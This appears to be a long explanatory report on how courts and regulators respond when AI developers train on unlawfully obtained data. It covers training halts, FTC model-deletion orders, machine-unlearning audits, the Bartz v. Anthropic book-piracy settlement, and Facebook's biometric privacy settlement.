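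The EU's Court of Justice may not give the guidance both sides had hoped for in a case that Like Company, a Hungarian web publisher, brought against Google over its Gemini chatbot. On 3 November 2026 Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, whose opinions advise the court but do not bind it, recommended that it leave the two questions about training unanswered. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia* (2026) gives two reasons: there is no evidence that Google trained on Like Company's articles, and the right the company relied on covers "online use" of press articles, which does not include training.

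Szpunar (2026), in *Like Company v Google Ireland Limited*, nevertheless discussed the substance and took the view that training involves copying protected works. If the Court of Justice follows the recommendation, the Munich appeal judges will have to interpret the text-mining exception themselves or refer a new question to it, which would further delay a final answer.

The same opinion could make another kind of injunction easier to obtain. Szpunar advised that a chatbot can, in some circumstances, infringe publishers' rights when it fetches their articles from the web and reuses them in its answers. An injunction against that practice would be easier to obey than the one in Munich, because a developer can stop fetching from a publisher's site without retraining its model. Outsiders could check compliance by asking the chatbot about that day's news.

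### China's app inspection campaigns

Each of these cases involves one developer, but China has used the threat of a halt against an entire market. *Privacy Law Enforcement Under Centralized Governance* (Jing, Li and colleagues, 2025) examines four campaigns that the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched with other agencies in October 2019, August 2020, July 2021 and February 2023.

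Every month or two, government agencies or their contractors test a selection of apps, usually popular ones. App stores must also check new submissions. If inspectors find a privacy violation, the provider gets a short deadline to fix it, for example five working days. If the provider misses the deadline, its app may be added to a public list of offenders or removed from app stores.

By June 2022 the ministry had reviewed over 3.22 million apps, and stores had removed at least 3,000. That is fewer than one app in a thousand. The totals don't show whether the rate was low because most apps already complied, because providers fixed problems in time, or because the reviews missed many violations.

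Jing and colleagues therefore interviewed 18 engineers and other technical staff who had taken their apps through the reviews. The interviewees thought the campaigns had reduced the number of apps that invade privacy and had made engineers take privacy more seriously. They also complained that different stores sent conflicting reports on the same app and treated popular apps more strictly. Some worried that other developers were using technical tricks to hide violations from the reviewers.

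This evidence about how companies react is useful but limited. The researchers recruited 15 of the 18 from online groups about privacy compliance, and people who join such groups probably work for companies that take the rules seriously. Nobody compared what the apps did before and after a campaign.

China's regulators can still act quickly. They can set five-day repair deadlines because inspectors run the app, see what it collects and can have it removed from the app stores. Jing and colleagues cite an average of 294 days for an FTC investigation under the US children's privacy law, though a whole investigation isn't directly comparable with a repair deadline.

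Only part of this would work on AI developers. Inspectors could catch a chatbot app that copies a user's contacts without permission, but not one that collects chats lawfully and then trains on them unlawfully. The scale also doesn't help much because there are so few large developers. Control over app stores does carry over, as DeepSeek's disappearance from the Italian stores suggests, though people can still reach many AI services through a browser.

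### Did the halts reach training?

The effect of a halt on training depends largely on when it comes. Meta paused before it had trained on Europeans' posts, so the pause kept those posts out of its models for eleven months. OpenAI and X had already used the data at issue, and a promise not to use it again doesn't remove what a model has learned from it.

Companies resumed using data mostly by changing notices and settings, but a few changes altered the training data itself. These included de-identification and the exclusion of minors' accounts in Brazil, a clear rule that an auditor could check. An objection form has limits even if the developer acts on every objection. For example, Meta can leave out the posts of a person who objected and still train on a friend's post about them.

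No outsider has measured how well any of this works. Public information about Meta's de-identification comes from the company and the regulator that negotiated it, and neither has published a test showing how much personal data remains.

### Speed, precedent and the cost to users

In the earlier worked example, a halt had a much higher expected cost than a fine of similar size, but the cost of real halts varies more. A ban on a running service, like the one on ChatGPT in Italy, costs the company income and gives rivals a chance to win its users. A pause in training may cost very little if the company can launch without the data, as Meta eventually did.

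Because most halts are temporary, regulators have the most influence just before they lift one. When OpenAI failed to run its information campaign properly, the Garante could have tried to reinstate the ban. It relied on a fine instead, and once the fine was annulled, OpenAI had suffered no lasting penalty for the failure. An authority can avoid this by requiring the company to meet the important conditions before the service returns.

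The Cross-Border Data Forum's more basic objection is that negotiated halts improve particular practices but don't clarify the law for other companies. Meta and X both stopped without any authority deciding that their training was unlawful. The EDPB's opinion, which grew out of the Meta case, partly clarifies the law, but it is general guidance and leaves each authority to judge the facts. A party that goes to court for a precedent may lose, as the consumer association did in Cologne, where the court's ruling on the law favoured Meta.

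Bans also affect people who have no complaint. Everyone in Italy lost access to ChatGPT for four weeks, including those who relied on it for work. The Munich judges answered that users can switch to another provider, which is reasonable when an order stops one company but would not be if regulators stopped several at once. A narrower order avoids most of this harm. X's undertaking, for example, restricted what the company could train on but left Grok available. However, a company under less pressure has less reason to offer more than the order demands.

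Authorities and claimants can also be wrong, and a company that wins its appeal after a long halt may never recover the customers it lost. Germany addresses this by requiring claimants to provide security if they enforce a judgment before it is final, and by making them liable for the damage if it is overturned. This protects developers, but it favours organisations like GEMA over individuals, few of whom could provide €400,000 in security to enforce both parts of an injunction.

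For a regulator that can act early, the best time is after the developer announces its plan and before training starts. At that point the developer has spent the least, users lose no service they already have, and the data is not yet in a model. But the regulator has to know about the plan. Meta told its users about its plan in advance, while X started without telling them.

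## Orders to delete data and models

A trained model can run without its training data, so a company ordered to erase every photo or message it collected unlawfully can still sell the model. It can even use the old model to help train a new one, for example by generating artificial images for it to learn from. Losing the data does hurt the company, because it can't train on the same files again. But Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *The Deletion Remedy*, argues that an order to delete only the data is too weak a deterrent unless something else, such as a large fine, offsets the gain the company keeps.

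A model deletion order is meant to remove that gain by requiring the company to delete whatever it built from the data. It can also stop harm that would otherwise continue. A model may reveal personal details it has memorised, and a face-recognition model trained on unlawfully obtained photos can identify people who don't appear in any of them.

### The FTC's orders since 2019

The FTC first used the remedy against Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested data from tens of millions of Facebook users. Most later orders copied that order's wording, which covers anything derived from the data "in whole or in part".

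| Company | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Cambridge Analytica (2019) | It told Facebook users that it would not collect identifiable information, then did | The data and any algorithms or equations derived from it |
| Everalbum (2021) | It misled users of its photo app about face recognition and about deleting their photos | Photos it should already have deleted, face data taken without consent, and models developed with users' face data |
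| WW and its subsidiary Kurbo (2022) | They collected children's data through a weight-loss app without proper parental consent | The data and models developed with it |
| Ring (2023) | It gave staff and contractors access to videos from customers' homes | Older recordings and face data, and models developed from them unless this was technically infeasible |
| Rite Aid (2023) | It used face recognition in its shops unfairly, and the system misidentified customers as criminals | Customers' photos and videos, and any models derived from them |
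| Gravy Analytics and Mobilewalla (January 2025) | They misused people's location data | The data and models developed with it |
| OkCupid (2026) | It shared users' photos with an AI company despite its privacy policy | Nothing |

Cambridge Analytica had shut down before the FTC brought its case, so the order set a precedent but had little practical effect. Everalbum was still in business and had to destroy its models within ninety days, according to the law firm Mintz (2024). The order covered these models even though Everalbum had combined its users' faces with publicly available datasets to build them.

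If the FTC repeated the Ring exception in an order against a large AI developer, the company might argue that deletion is infeasible because it can't separate the unlawful data's effects from the rest of the model. To rule out this argument, the order would have to make clear that destroying the whole model is always feasible.

The FTC has not sought model deletion in every case where it could have. In 2023 it accused Amazon of keeping children's Alexa voice recordings and using them to train voice recognition. Amazon had to stop building or improving models with recordings it should have deleted, but it could keep the models it already had.

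The OkCupid settlement was milder still. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) forbids OkCupid and Match Group Americas from misrepresenting how they handle personal data, but doesn't require them to delete any. Clarifai, which had received the photos, was not a party to the case, and the FTC had not accused it of wrongdoing. Yet in April 2026 Clarifai said it had deleted the photos and the models trained on them, according to Reuters' *AI company deleted OKCupid user photos, data after FTC scrutiny* (2026). An informal request from the FTC or criticism from members of Congress may have prompted the deletion. Clarifai had obtained the photos in 2014, so it had almost twelve years to profit from them, and deleting them doesn't recover any profit it made.

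The FTC may be losing interest in deletion orders. On the day the agency announced the OkCupid settlement, Commissioner Mark Meador said that people view deleting data and algorithms as one of "the more extreme measures" (Hughes and Whitford, 2026, *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies*). He added that all options remained available. Three months earlier, the FTC had withdrawn a 2024 order against Rytr, a generative AI company, because it considered the order an undue burden on AI innovation (Ensor and Feldman, 2026, *What Businesses Offering AI Should Expect From The FTC*). Hogan Lovells' *In rare move, FTC sets aside Rytr Order for burdening AI innovation* predicts that the agency will require evidence of consumer harm before it calls a practice unfair. The FTC could still order deletion when a company has deceived its users, as in most of the cases above.

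Other authorities have also ordered or sought deletion. In January 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator ordered the payment company Alipay to destroy a model that predicted which users were likely to run short of funds. Alipay had built it with data about some 40 million people who had not properly consented (Lee, 2025, *Beyond Algorithmic Disgorgement*). European authorities have ordered Clearview to delete data. In the United States, Texas asked a court to make Meta destroy its face-recognition models but settled the case for money, and *The New York Times* wants a court to order OpenAI to destroy its models that contain the newspaper's articles.

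When Wilf-Townsend wrote in 2025, no US court had ruled on when model deletion is appropriate. The companies subject to the FTC's deletion orders had agreed to them or, in Cambridge Analytica's case, had not opposed them. A large developer with a valuable model would have much more reason to fight such an order.

### When deletion is out of proportion

Wilf-Townsend calls the FTC's wording a "no bad bytes" rule, because if any of the training data was unlawful, the developer must delete the whole model, however little that data contributed and however careful the developer was. The rule was reasonable for Cambridge Analytica and Everalbum, whose specialised models probably owed most of their value to the unlawful data, but it is much harder to defend for a large language model. Shakespeare's complete works, for example, would make up about 0.000009% of the text that OpenAI reportedly used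 to train GPT-4.

Suppose a developer spent $500 million on a model and 0.1% of its training data was unlawful. Assume for simplicity that the model is worth what it cost and that every piece of data contributed equally. The unlawful data then accounts for $500,000 of the model's value, but an order to delete the model would destroy all $500 million, a thousand times as much.

As with fines, a low chance of enforcement can justify a penalty larger than the gain from the breach. But if we ignore appeals and delay, the expected penalty from destroying this model exceeds the gain whenever authorities act against more than one such breach in a thousand. The next table shows how this result depends on what the unlawful data contributed, without assuming that all data is equally valuable.

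| Share of the model's value from unlawful data | Gain from the breach | Value destroyed, compared with the gain | Chance of enforcement at which the two match |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $500,000 | 1,000 times | 0.1% |
| 5% | $25 million | 20 times | 5% |
| 80% | $400 million | 1.25 times | 80% |

A small dataset can be worth far more than its size suggests. If a developer turns a general model into a medical one by training it further on unlawfully obtained patient records, those records may account for most of what customers pay for. But a developer that could have trained nearly the same model without the 0.1% gained almost nothing from it. The loss from deletion is also uncertain, because retraining may cost less than the original $500 million, or the developer may lose its customers while it retrains.

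Wilf-Townsend is particularly worried about private lawsuits. A regulator can choose not to seek deletion when it would do more harm than good. But a plaintiff with a claim worth a few thousand dollars could threaten to have a $500 million model destroyed, and the developer might pay millions to avoid the risk. Investors might then refuse to fund useful models.

Wilf-Townsend proposes that a judge should first estimate roughly how much of the model's value came from the unlawful data. If most of it did, deletion is usually appropriate. If only a little did, the judge should ask whether the developer knew it was breaking the law, how much harm the model would still cause, who else relies on it, and whether a milder order would be enough. Courts already do something similar when a building extends slightly onto a neighbour's land. If the builder made an honest mistake and removal would be very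 expensive, they usually let the building stand and make its owner pay the neighbour.

One weakness of this test is that judges would have to put a value on the data. Margot Kaminski points out in a 2025 review for Jotwell that this is one of the difficulties model deletion was supposed to avoid. Techniques that trace a model's behaviour back to particular training data might eventually help. Frazier and Lee (2026) discuss them in *Scaling Laws* among the alternatives to deletion.

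The other weakness appears when a developer has wronged millions of people slightly. If it unlawfully scraped everyone's posts, each person's share of the data is too small to justify deletion on its own, even though together those posts made up most of the model's training data. Wilf-Townsend accepts this and suggests that people sue together so that the court can weigh all their interests at once.

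### Harm from creating a model and harm from using it

Lee argues that regulators use one name for two different remedies. When a company trains a model on data it had no right to use, deletion takes away what the company gained by breaking the law, whatever the model does. When a lawfully trained model causes harm, for example by rejecting women's job applications, deletion works more like a product recall, which protects people from a dangerous product whether or not anyone did something wrong in making it.

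The distinction matters when an authority chooses an order. The FTC objected to how Rite Aid had used face recognition in its shops, but its deletion order covered models derived from the customer images the company had collected. Lee doubts that this addressed the problem. Staff who wrongly accused customers of shoplifting could continue to do so without those models. The FTC's five-year ban on face recognition in Rite Aid's shops addressed the harm more directly.

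Lee draws on product recalls to address harm from a model's use. Recalls usually start with warnings and minor repairs and end with a halt to production and refunds. An AI developer might have to warn users, then retrain the model for certain tasks, and withdraw it only if that fails. This approach suits a breach of data law less well, because warning users leaves the developer with data it should never have had.

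Deletion may punish the wrong company, even when a model was created unlawfully. The FTC could have ordered OkCupid to delete its own models, but it was Clarifai that had used the photos for training. The FTC had made Rite Aid tell companies that received its customer images to delete them and any models derived from them. Requiring OkCupid to give Clarifai a similar instruction would have been an obvious term for the OkCupid order. Destroying a model that many other products rely on can also hurt businesses that did nothing wrong, and it does not remove copies that others have already downloaded.

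### The case for a severe remedy

Defenders of model deletion reply that a milder remedy often leaves lawbreaking profitable. In its comments on the Everalbum settlement, the World Privacy Forum compared letting a company keep the model to letting it keep the proceeds of its misconduct. An authority has to estimate those proceeds and prove its estimate if it relies on a fine, but it can order a model deleted without working out what the model is worth.

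The argument is strongest in the United States because the FTC has limited power to fine companies. Reuters notes that the agency could not impose a penalty for the violations alleged against OkCupid. In 2021 the Supreme Court also ruled that the FTC could not use its main route to court to make companies give up past profits. Kaminski suggests that commissioners may have promoted model deletion as a substitute for the powers they had lost. Deletion is probably still allowed after the 2021 ruling because it takes no money from the company and applies only to future use of the model.

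Supporters also expect the threat of deletion to make developers keep better records. A company that could lose a whole model over one dataset has a strong reason to check where its data came from and to keep doubtful material separate. The 0.1% example can therefore support either side, since the developer may lose very little by leaving out such a small part of the data.

That reply is most convincing when the developer could have known that the data was unlawful. But checking cannot reveal every problem in trillions of words gathered by several suppliers, and the law on training is still unsettled. No one has shown that the FTC's orders changed how other companies train models. None of the orders in the table required a company to destroy a large general-purpose language model, so developers of such models may reasonably doubt that the threat applies to them.

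### Cheaper remedies, from deleting files to retraining

An authority that considers deletion excessive has several other options, listed here from cheapest to most expensive for a typical large model.

| Remedy | What the developer does | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the source files | Erases the unlawful data and its copies | The model and everything it learned |
| Filter the output | Blocks certain requests or answers | The data's influence on the model's parameters |
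| Machine unlearning | Adjusts the model to reduce the influence of particular data | Possibly traces of the data, and often a less capable model |
| Retrain | Trains a new model without the data | Nothing in the new model, if the developer found all the data |

Deleting source files is a suitable remedy when holding them was the violation. Anthropic's copyright settlement, for instance, required it to destroy pirated books but not its models. Deletion also prevents the files from being leaked or used for further training, but it does little for someone whose personal details a chatbot can already repeat.

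Filters take effect quickly, and outsiders can test them by asking the questions they are meant to block. They usually catch the most common requests but miss some unusual ones, and a determined user may find a way around them. A court could combine a filter with a fee for each output that still resembles a protected work, though a fee makes more sense for songs than for medical records. As Wilf-Townsend notes, the court would then have to decide how close a resemblance must be to count and find a reliable way to detect it.

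The cost of retraining depends on when the data entered the model. Developers usually train a general model first, then fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller collection. If the unlawful data entered only during fine-tuning, the developer can repeat that stage from the general model. If the data was in the original collection, the developer has to start again, which in the earlier example could cost close to $500 million. An authority should therefore establish when the data entered the model before it accepts that retraining is too expensive.

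### Does machine unlearning work?

Reliable machine unlearning would be the obvious compromise, because the developer could keep its $500 million model and remove the influence of the unlawful 0.1% of the training data. Research published in November 2026 suggests that unlearning methods do not yet work well enough for a regulator to accept them without further proof.

In *Deletion You Can Check*, Gulati and Wunder (2026) fine-tuned two small language models on sets of 1,000 documents, then tried to make the models forget 200 of the documents. As a control, they repeated the fine-tuning without those 200. A sound test should find no sign that the control was fine-tuned on them.

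A common test compares how a model responds to the deleted documents and to documents it has supposedly never seen. A score of 0.5 means the test doesn't distinguish the two groups, while a score near 0 or 1 means it separates them almost perfectly. With documents from one collection of books, control models failed the test, with scores as low as 0.122, even though their fine-tuning had never included the deleted documents.

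For at least one of the two models, the problem was that the books in the comparison group differed from the deleted ones, including in whether the original model had probably seen them before the experiment began. When Gulati and Wunder instead compared the deleted documents with unused ones from the same source, that model's control score rose from 0.257 to 0.523, close to the ideal.

They then tested three unlearning methods on scientific papers, where the control had behaved as it should. To pass, a model had to meet three conditions:

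- Its score had to be between 0.45 and 0.55.
- Its predictions of the deleted documents had to worsen by at least half as much as they did after retraining, with little change for the documents it was meant to keep.
- Its perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, could rise by no more than 10% on other documents.

None of the tested settings passed. Some models would have passed on the score alone, but only because unlearning had badly damaged them. Such a model may respond to all documents alike, which looks like forgetting if nobody checks what else it has lost.

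This was a small experiment on models with between one and two billion parameters, and the researchers removed only documents added during fine-tuning. Removing data from the original training of a much larger model could be harder, and the result would certainly be harder to check, because the control would require another full training run.

Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, tested eleven methods for making a model forget data, using models of up to eight billion parameters. They checked whether each method made the model forget, preserved the rest of its knowledge, hid from outsiders that anything had been deleted, and gave the developer evidence that the deletion had worked. No method did all four. In their main comparison, eight of the eleven produced usable evidence, but only one preserved the rest of the model's knowledge well enough, and outsiders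 could tell what that method had deleted.

The proposed improvement keeps the original model running to draft answers, then rejects drafts that appear to use the deleted material. This may give users better answers, but it would not satisfy an order to destroy the original model. Part of the method also trains the new model directly on the measure that the developer would offer as evidence, so a regulator should be wary of a good score on that measure.

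Both studies' audits compare the model before and after unlearning. A user who can only ask a chatbot questions can't do this, and neither can a regulator once the developer has destroyed the old model. The regulator would have to run the test before ordering the destruction. *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition* (2026) also warns that people could misuse such techniques to search a model for leftover information, which is a reason to restrict access to them.

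If reliable tests existed, authorities would still have to decide how often to use them. *Governing AI Forgetting* (Lin, Ding and colleagues, 2026) presents an economic model of an auditor and a company that receives deletion requests. In the model, the auditor can sometimes inspect less as requests increase, because the company's unlearning gets weaker and violations become easier to detect. But this result assumes unlearning with mathematical guarantees, which large language models still lack, so cutting inspections on this basis would be risky.

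### How companies certify deletion

In practice, authorities rely heavily on the company's word. The twenty-year OkCupid order doesn't involve deletion, but it shows what the FTC can require. The companies must send the FTC a compliance report after one year, sworn under penalty of perjury, and create records for ten years. The FTC can also ask for more documents, question employees and pose as a customer.

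These powers are considerable, but the reports go to the FTC, and the order does not require anyone to publish them. A false statement could lead to prosecution if someone discovers it. To find one, the FTC would have to look for backups, copies held by other companies and newer models built using the old one.

The public may learn little about a company's deletions, and might have learned nothing about Clarifai's if a journalist and a politician had not asked questions. Clarifai certified to the FTC on 7 April 2026 that it had deleted the photos, and Reuters saw a document confirming this. The office of Lori Trahan, a member of Congress who had criticised the settlement, relayed the statement that the company had also deleted the models. Clarifai did not tell Reuters how many models it had deleted or how long it had used them.

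A more useful certificate would list each deleted model, the dates the company used it, and everyone who had received a copy, and would state whether any newer model came from it. The authority could publish most of this without exposing anyone's personal data.

### The Google Incognito settlement

Private claimants can also negotiate deletion. In *Brown v. Google*, a lawsuit filed in California in 2020, users accused Google of collecting data about their browsing in Incognito, the private mode of its Chrome browser. In a settlement filed in April 2024, Google agreed to delete or de-identify billions of browsing records. It also agreed to explain its data collection more clearly and, for five years, to let Incognito users block third-party cookies by default.

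The users' lawyers valued the settlement at more than $5 billion, but Google did not have to pay that money to anyone, so the figure is hard to compare with a fine. A Google spokesperson said the company had never linked the data to individuals or used it for personalisation. If so, the deletion protected users' privacy, but Google lost little by it. The terms covered stored records and future practices, and did not require Google to destroy any models.

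The settlement still required Google to delete data that no regulator had made it delete. The users' lawyers had years to demand internal documents and question Google's staff, so they could negotiate over particular kinds of records. They had less bargaining power over money because the judge had refused in 2022 to let the users claim damages as a class. The settlement paid the users nothing, but it left them free to sue Google individually for damages.

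## Lawsuits for damages in the United States

Unlike the Incognito users, three authors who sued Anthropic in August 2024 got permission to claim damages for a whole class. A year later, the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion for downloading pirated books. ABC News' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) quotes one of the plaintiffs' lawyers, who called it the largest known copyright recovery in history. The case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*, also left an unusually good record of what Anthropic did before and after the lawsuit.

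### Standing and arbitration

A plaintiff in a US federal court needs standing, which means a concrete injury that the defendant caused and the court can remedy. Showing only that the defendant broke a rule is not enough. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly flagged 8,185 people as possible terrorists or criminals. The Supreme Court let only the 1,853 whose reports had gone to other businesses claim damages for the error.

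Harm can be hard to show in privacy claims about training. Someone whose old forum posts are in a training set may struggle to say how that harmed them. Copyright owners have an easier time, because unlicensed copying interferes with their property. State courts can also be less strict about harm than federal ones. The Illinois Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue under BIPA, the state's biometric privacy law, without showing any harm beyond the violation.

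Arbitration clauses stop many other cases. A company's terms of use may require customers to take disputes to a private arbitrator individually instead of joining a class action. The Supreme Court has generally enforced such clauses since 2011, and few people will pursue a claim on their own if it is worth only a few hundred dollars.

These clauses normally bind only people who accepted the terms. That excludes an author whose book Anthropic downloaded or a stranger whose photo a company scrapes. A developer that misuses its own users' chats may therefore be safer from class actions than one that takes data from people it has never dealt with. Other companies can't always rely on a developer's clauses. Law360's *ChatGPT Users' Antitrust Suit Against Microsoft Gets Trimmed* reports that Microsoft failed in September 2026 to force ChatGPT users' claims into arbitration, although that suit concerned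 competition in cloud computing, not privacy.

### Certification, discovery and settlement

A judge certifies a proposed class only if its members' claims raise the same main questions and those questions matter more than the differences between members. The Incognito users failed this test for damages because some might have known about the tracking and accepted it, which the court would have had to examine for each user.

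In *Bartz*, Judge William Alsup certified a class of rights holders whose books were in two pirate collections, Library Genesis (LibGen) and the Pirate Library Mirror. To keep the claims alike, he limited the class to books with a standard identification number and a timely US copyright registration. The final list had 482,460 books. Anthropic had pirated more than seven million copies, but these included duplicates, so we can't calculate from the two figures what share of the books the class covered.

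Class certification greatly increases the pressure on a defendant, which then faces hundreds of thousands of claims at one trial. Anthropic asked an appeals court to review the decision, saying it faced "inordinate pressure" to settle regardless of the merits, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Seeks Appeal of Authors' Class in AI Training Dispute* (2025). The class replied that a verdict need not destroy the company. A defendant that appeals usually has to post a bond to guarantee payment, and the two sides had agreed to cap Anthropic's bond at $5 billion, according to *Class Responds To Anthropic, Amici's Attempt At Immediate Appeal* (Mealey's, 2025). The parties settled before the appeals court decided whether to hear the case.

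Before trial, each side can also demand the other's documents and question its staff under oath. This stage, called discovery, can reveal the training pipeline, which outsiders almost never see. Fear of discovery may lead developers to publish less about their data, but they can't simply refuse a court. In *Bartz*, discovery produced internal emails about piracy and a spreadsheet showing what data went into various models. Anthropic took the spreadsheet back in April 2025, and the two sides were still disputing it when Alsup issued the main ruling in June.

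Most certified class actions end in a settlement, which needs the judge's approval. The *Bartz et al. v. Anthropic PBC Notice* gave rights holders four options: claim a payment, object, do nothing, or leave the class and keep the right to sue. Those who stay in the class give up the claims listed in the settlement's release, even if they collect no money.

### Why statutory damages decide which cases lawyers bring

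If each of the 482,460 books had lost one $10 sale, the class would have lost about $4.8 million. The court valued the class lawyers' time at about $27.1 million, so a claim for those losses would not have paid for their work. The authors could also have claimed profits that Anthropic made from the copying, but tracing a share of a chatbot's profits to one novel is very difficult.

US copyright law avoids the problem for works registered in time. The owner can ask for statutory damages, which start at $750 per work and can reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful.

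| Amount per book | Where it comes from | Total for 482,460 books |
|---|---|---|
| $750 | Usual legal minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109 | Settlement, before fees and costs | $1.5 billion |
| $30,000 | Maximum if the infringement was not wilful | $14.5 billion |
| $150,000 | Maximum if it was wilful | $72.4 billion |

The settlement came to about four times the minimum and 2% of the maximum. Many authors objected that this was too little. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, who approved the settlement, answered that they had not allowed for the risk of losing. Her *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026) also cited an earlier warning that a multi-billion-dollar verdict for a large class could itself violate the defendant's constitutional rights. The $72 billion figure was therefore never a realistic forecast,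 but it mattered as a threat to a company with annual revenue of more than $1 billion, according to Alsup's June 2025 ruling.

The same rule leaves out authors who did not register in time. Several Italian publishers tried to join the class and failed, as did authors whose publishers had neglected the paperwork. Those excluded keep their claims but generally can't seek statutory damages. A developer that pirates mostly unregistered or foreign books therefore faces a much weaker threat in American courts for the same conduct.

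### Who gets the $1.5 billion

The class lawyers first asked for $300 million, then for $187.5 million. Martínez-Olguín awarded them $101.6 million, which was 6.8% of the fund and 3.75 times the value of their hours. Lawyers need some premium to take such cases, because they earn nothing when they lose.

Rights holders claimed 449,731 of the books, or 93%. The unclaimed shares go to those who did claim, which nearly offsets the fees and costs. Each claimed book should bring about $3,060 before interest. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* estimates $3,127, based on an earlier, lower count of claims. If a publishing contract is still in force, the author and publisher usually get half each. Bloomsbury, which has 14,087 titles on the list, could receive about $21 million.

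Anthropic is paying the settlement in instalments. Class lawyers Susman Godfrey and Lieff Cabraser put the first payment at about $2,204 a book in their *Status Report* (2026), filed in September. The Anthropic Copyright Settlement website later gave the week of 23 November 2026 as the expected date for sending it. The last $450 million is due by 25 September 2027, or earlier if Anthropic has a qualifying funding event.

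The appeals have not threatened the settlement itself. Two groups of law firms appealed in August because the judge had excluded them from the fees, but the agreement lets payments go ahead during an appeal that concerns only fees. One author also tried to appeal over the substance of the settlement, including its treatment of unregistered books. The writer Courtney Milan speculated that this could delay payments considerably. The class lawyers argued that the author had missed the 19 August deadline, and the administrator kept preparing the payments.

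### What Anthropic had to change

Anthropic must destroy the pirated files. It can keep its models, and the settlement does not stop it from training on books it obtains in other ways. Some authors asked the court to have the models deleted, to set up licensing schemes, or to end training on scanned books. Martínez-Olguín said these requests went beyond what the settlement could provide.

The case against the models was also weaker than news coverage suggested. Anthropic states in the settlement that it did not train any large language model it has released commercially on any part of the two pirate collections. Alsup had found that the company used parts of both collections to train models. Both statements can be true if Anthropic never released those models commercially, but the public has no way to check.

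In the settlement, class members gave up only their claims about past copying for training. They kept any claim about what Claude produces or about Anthropic's conduct from 25 August 2025 onwards. Rights holders withdrew 1,802 books from the settlement, and statutory damages for those books could reach $270 million. About 100 authors and publishers who opted out have since filed their own suits.

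### Had Anthropic already stopped pirating books?

The *Order on Fair Use* (2025) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lets readers compare the company's conduct with the dates of the lawsuits.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Early 2021 | Anthropic downloads Books3, a pirate collection of 196,640 books |
| June 2021 | It downloads at least five million copies from LibGen |
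| July 2022 | It downloads at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror |
| September to December 2023 | Authors and *The New York Times* sue OpenAI; music publishers sue Anthropic over lyrics |
| February 2024 | Anthropic hires Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project |
| Spring 2024 | Turvey asks publishers about licences, lets the talks lapse, and turns to buying print books in bulk |
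| August 2024 | The *Bartz* authors sue |

Anthropic moved to buying books several months before the *Bartz* suit, so the suit can't have caused the change. But the company already knew it could be sued. Music publishers had sued it four months before it hired Turvey, and the internal documents include a remark that it had become "not so gung ho about" training on pirated books "for legal reasons". This is unusually direct evidence that the threat of liability influenced a developer's choice of data, but it doesn't show which lawsuit mattered, if any single one did.

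The threat had less effect on the files Anthropic already had. The company kept the pirated books even after its doubts began, and planned to store everything forever. Destroying those books is the only change in data handling that clearly came from this lawsuit.

Anthropic switched to buying millions of print books, many of them second-hand, cutting off the bindings, scanning the pages and discarding the paper. Judge Alsup held that this was fair use, as was training on the books. He also held that keeping a permanent library of pirated copies was not fair use and that buying copies later did not excuse it, according to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC*.

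A rough calculation suggests that piracy was a bad bargain for Anthropic. If buying and scanning a book costs $20, seven million copies would have cost $140 million, and the settlement cost almost eleven times as much. Ignoring delay, piracy would have made financial sense only if the company had thought its chance of having to pay such a settlement was below about 9%. The $20 is a guess, however, and the calculation leaves out what Anthropic gained from having a huge library in 2021, when it was a new company in a hurry and its chief executive wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog".

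Other companies are likely to learn from Alsup's ruling that they can buy one used copy of a book instead of asking for a licence. This is disappointing for authors, who earn nothing from the sale of a used copy.

### Have other developers changed how they get data?

Most of the evidence concerns deals. Alsup noted that another large technology company had licensed books for training from a major publisher at about the time Turvey let the talks with publishers lapse. Udio and Suno, two music-generation companies sued by record companies, settled in late 2025, Udio with Universal Music and Suno with Warner Music. Both promised new services for 2026 built on licensed music. These promises are more significant than a new privacy policy because they concern the training data itself. But both companies wanted to end a lawsuit when they made them, and the July 2026 judgment against Suno in Munich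 shows that its settlement with Warner did not resolve its dispute with songwriters.

Licences are weak evidence that lawsuits deter developers from using data without permission. OpenAI signed one with the Associated Press in July 2023, before any news publisher had sued it, and a developer may want a licence to get a steady supply of new articles. A company can also license some data and scrape the rest. Nobody has compared what developers put into their training sets before and after the *Bartz* settlement.

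The law is also still unsettled. Alsup's ruling does not bind other courts. In September 2026, the parties to the combined copyright suits against OpenAI and Microsoft asked Judge Sidney Stein in New York to decide the fair use question without a trial. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that Stein has since accepted 56 briefs from outside groups. If courts decide that training itself infringes copyright, buying and scanning books will no longer be legally safe.

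### Facebook and face recognition

Biometric privacy lawsuits go back further, as Illinois residents have been suing under BIPA for more than a decade. Facebook's "Tag Suggestions" feature scanned photos for faces and suggested names for them. Illinois users sued in 2015, saying the company had never obtained the written release the law requires. In 2019 a federal appeals court held that making a face template without consent was a concrete injury, so the users had standing.

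Facebook offered $550 million in January 2020 and raised this to $650 million after Judge James Donato questioned whether it was enough. The class of about 6.9 million people could have claimed $6.9 billion at BIPA's lower rate of $1,000 each. The settlement was therefore less than a tenth of the legal minimum, whereas the *Bartz* settlement was four times the minimum. Donato approved the Facebook settlement in 2021, and wrote the warning about multi-billion-dollar verdicts that Martínez-Olguín later quoted. Unlike Facebook, Clearview lacked the cash to pay a settlement, so it settled its own biometric class action with a stake in the company.

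The settlement required Facebook to switch face recognition off for users who had not chosen it, and to delete class members' templates unless they consented. The company went much further in November 2021, when it closed the whole system worldwide.

There are several other possible reasons for the closure:

- A 2019 settlement with the FTC, which carried a $5 billion penalty, had already required Facebook to get clear consent for new uses of face recognition.
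- Texas was already investigating the same feature.
- A former employee had just leaked internal documents, and the company was changing its name to Meta amid very bad publicity.
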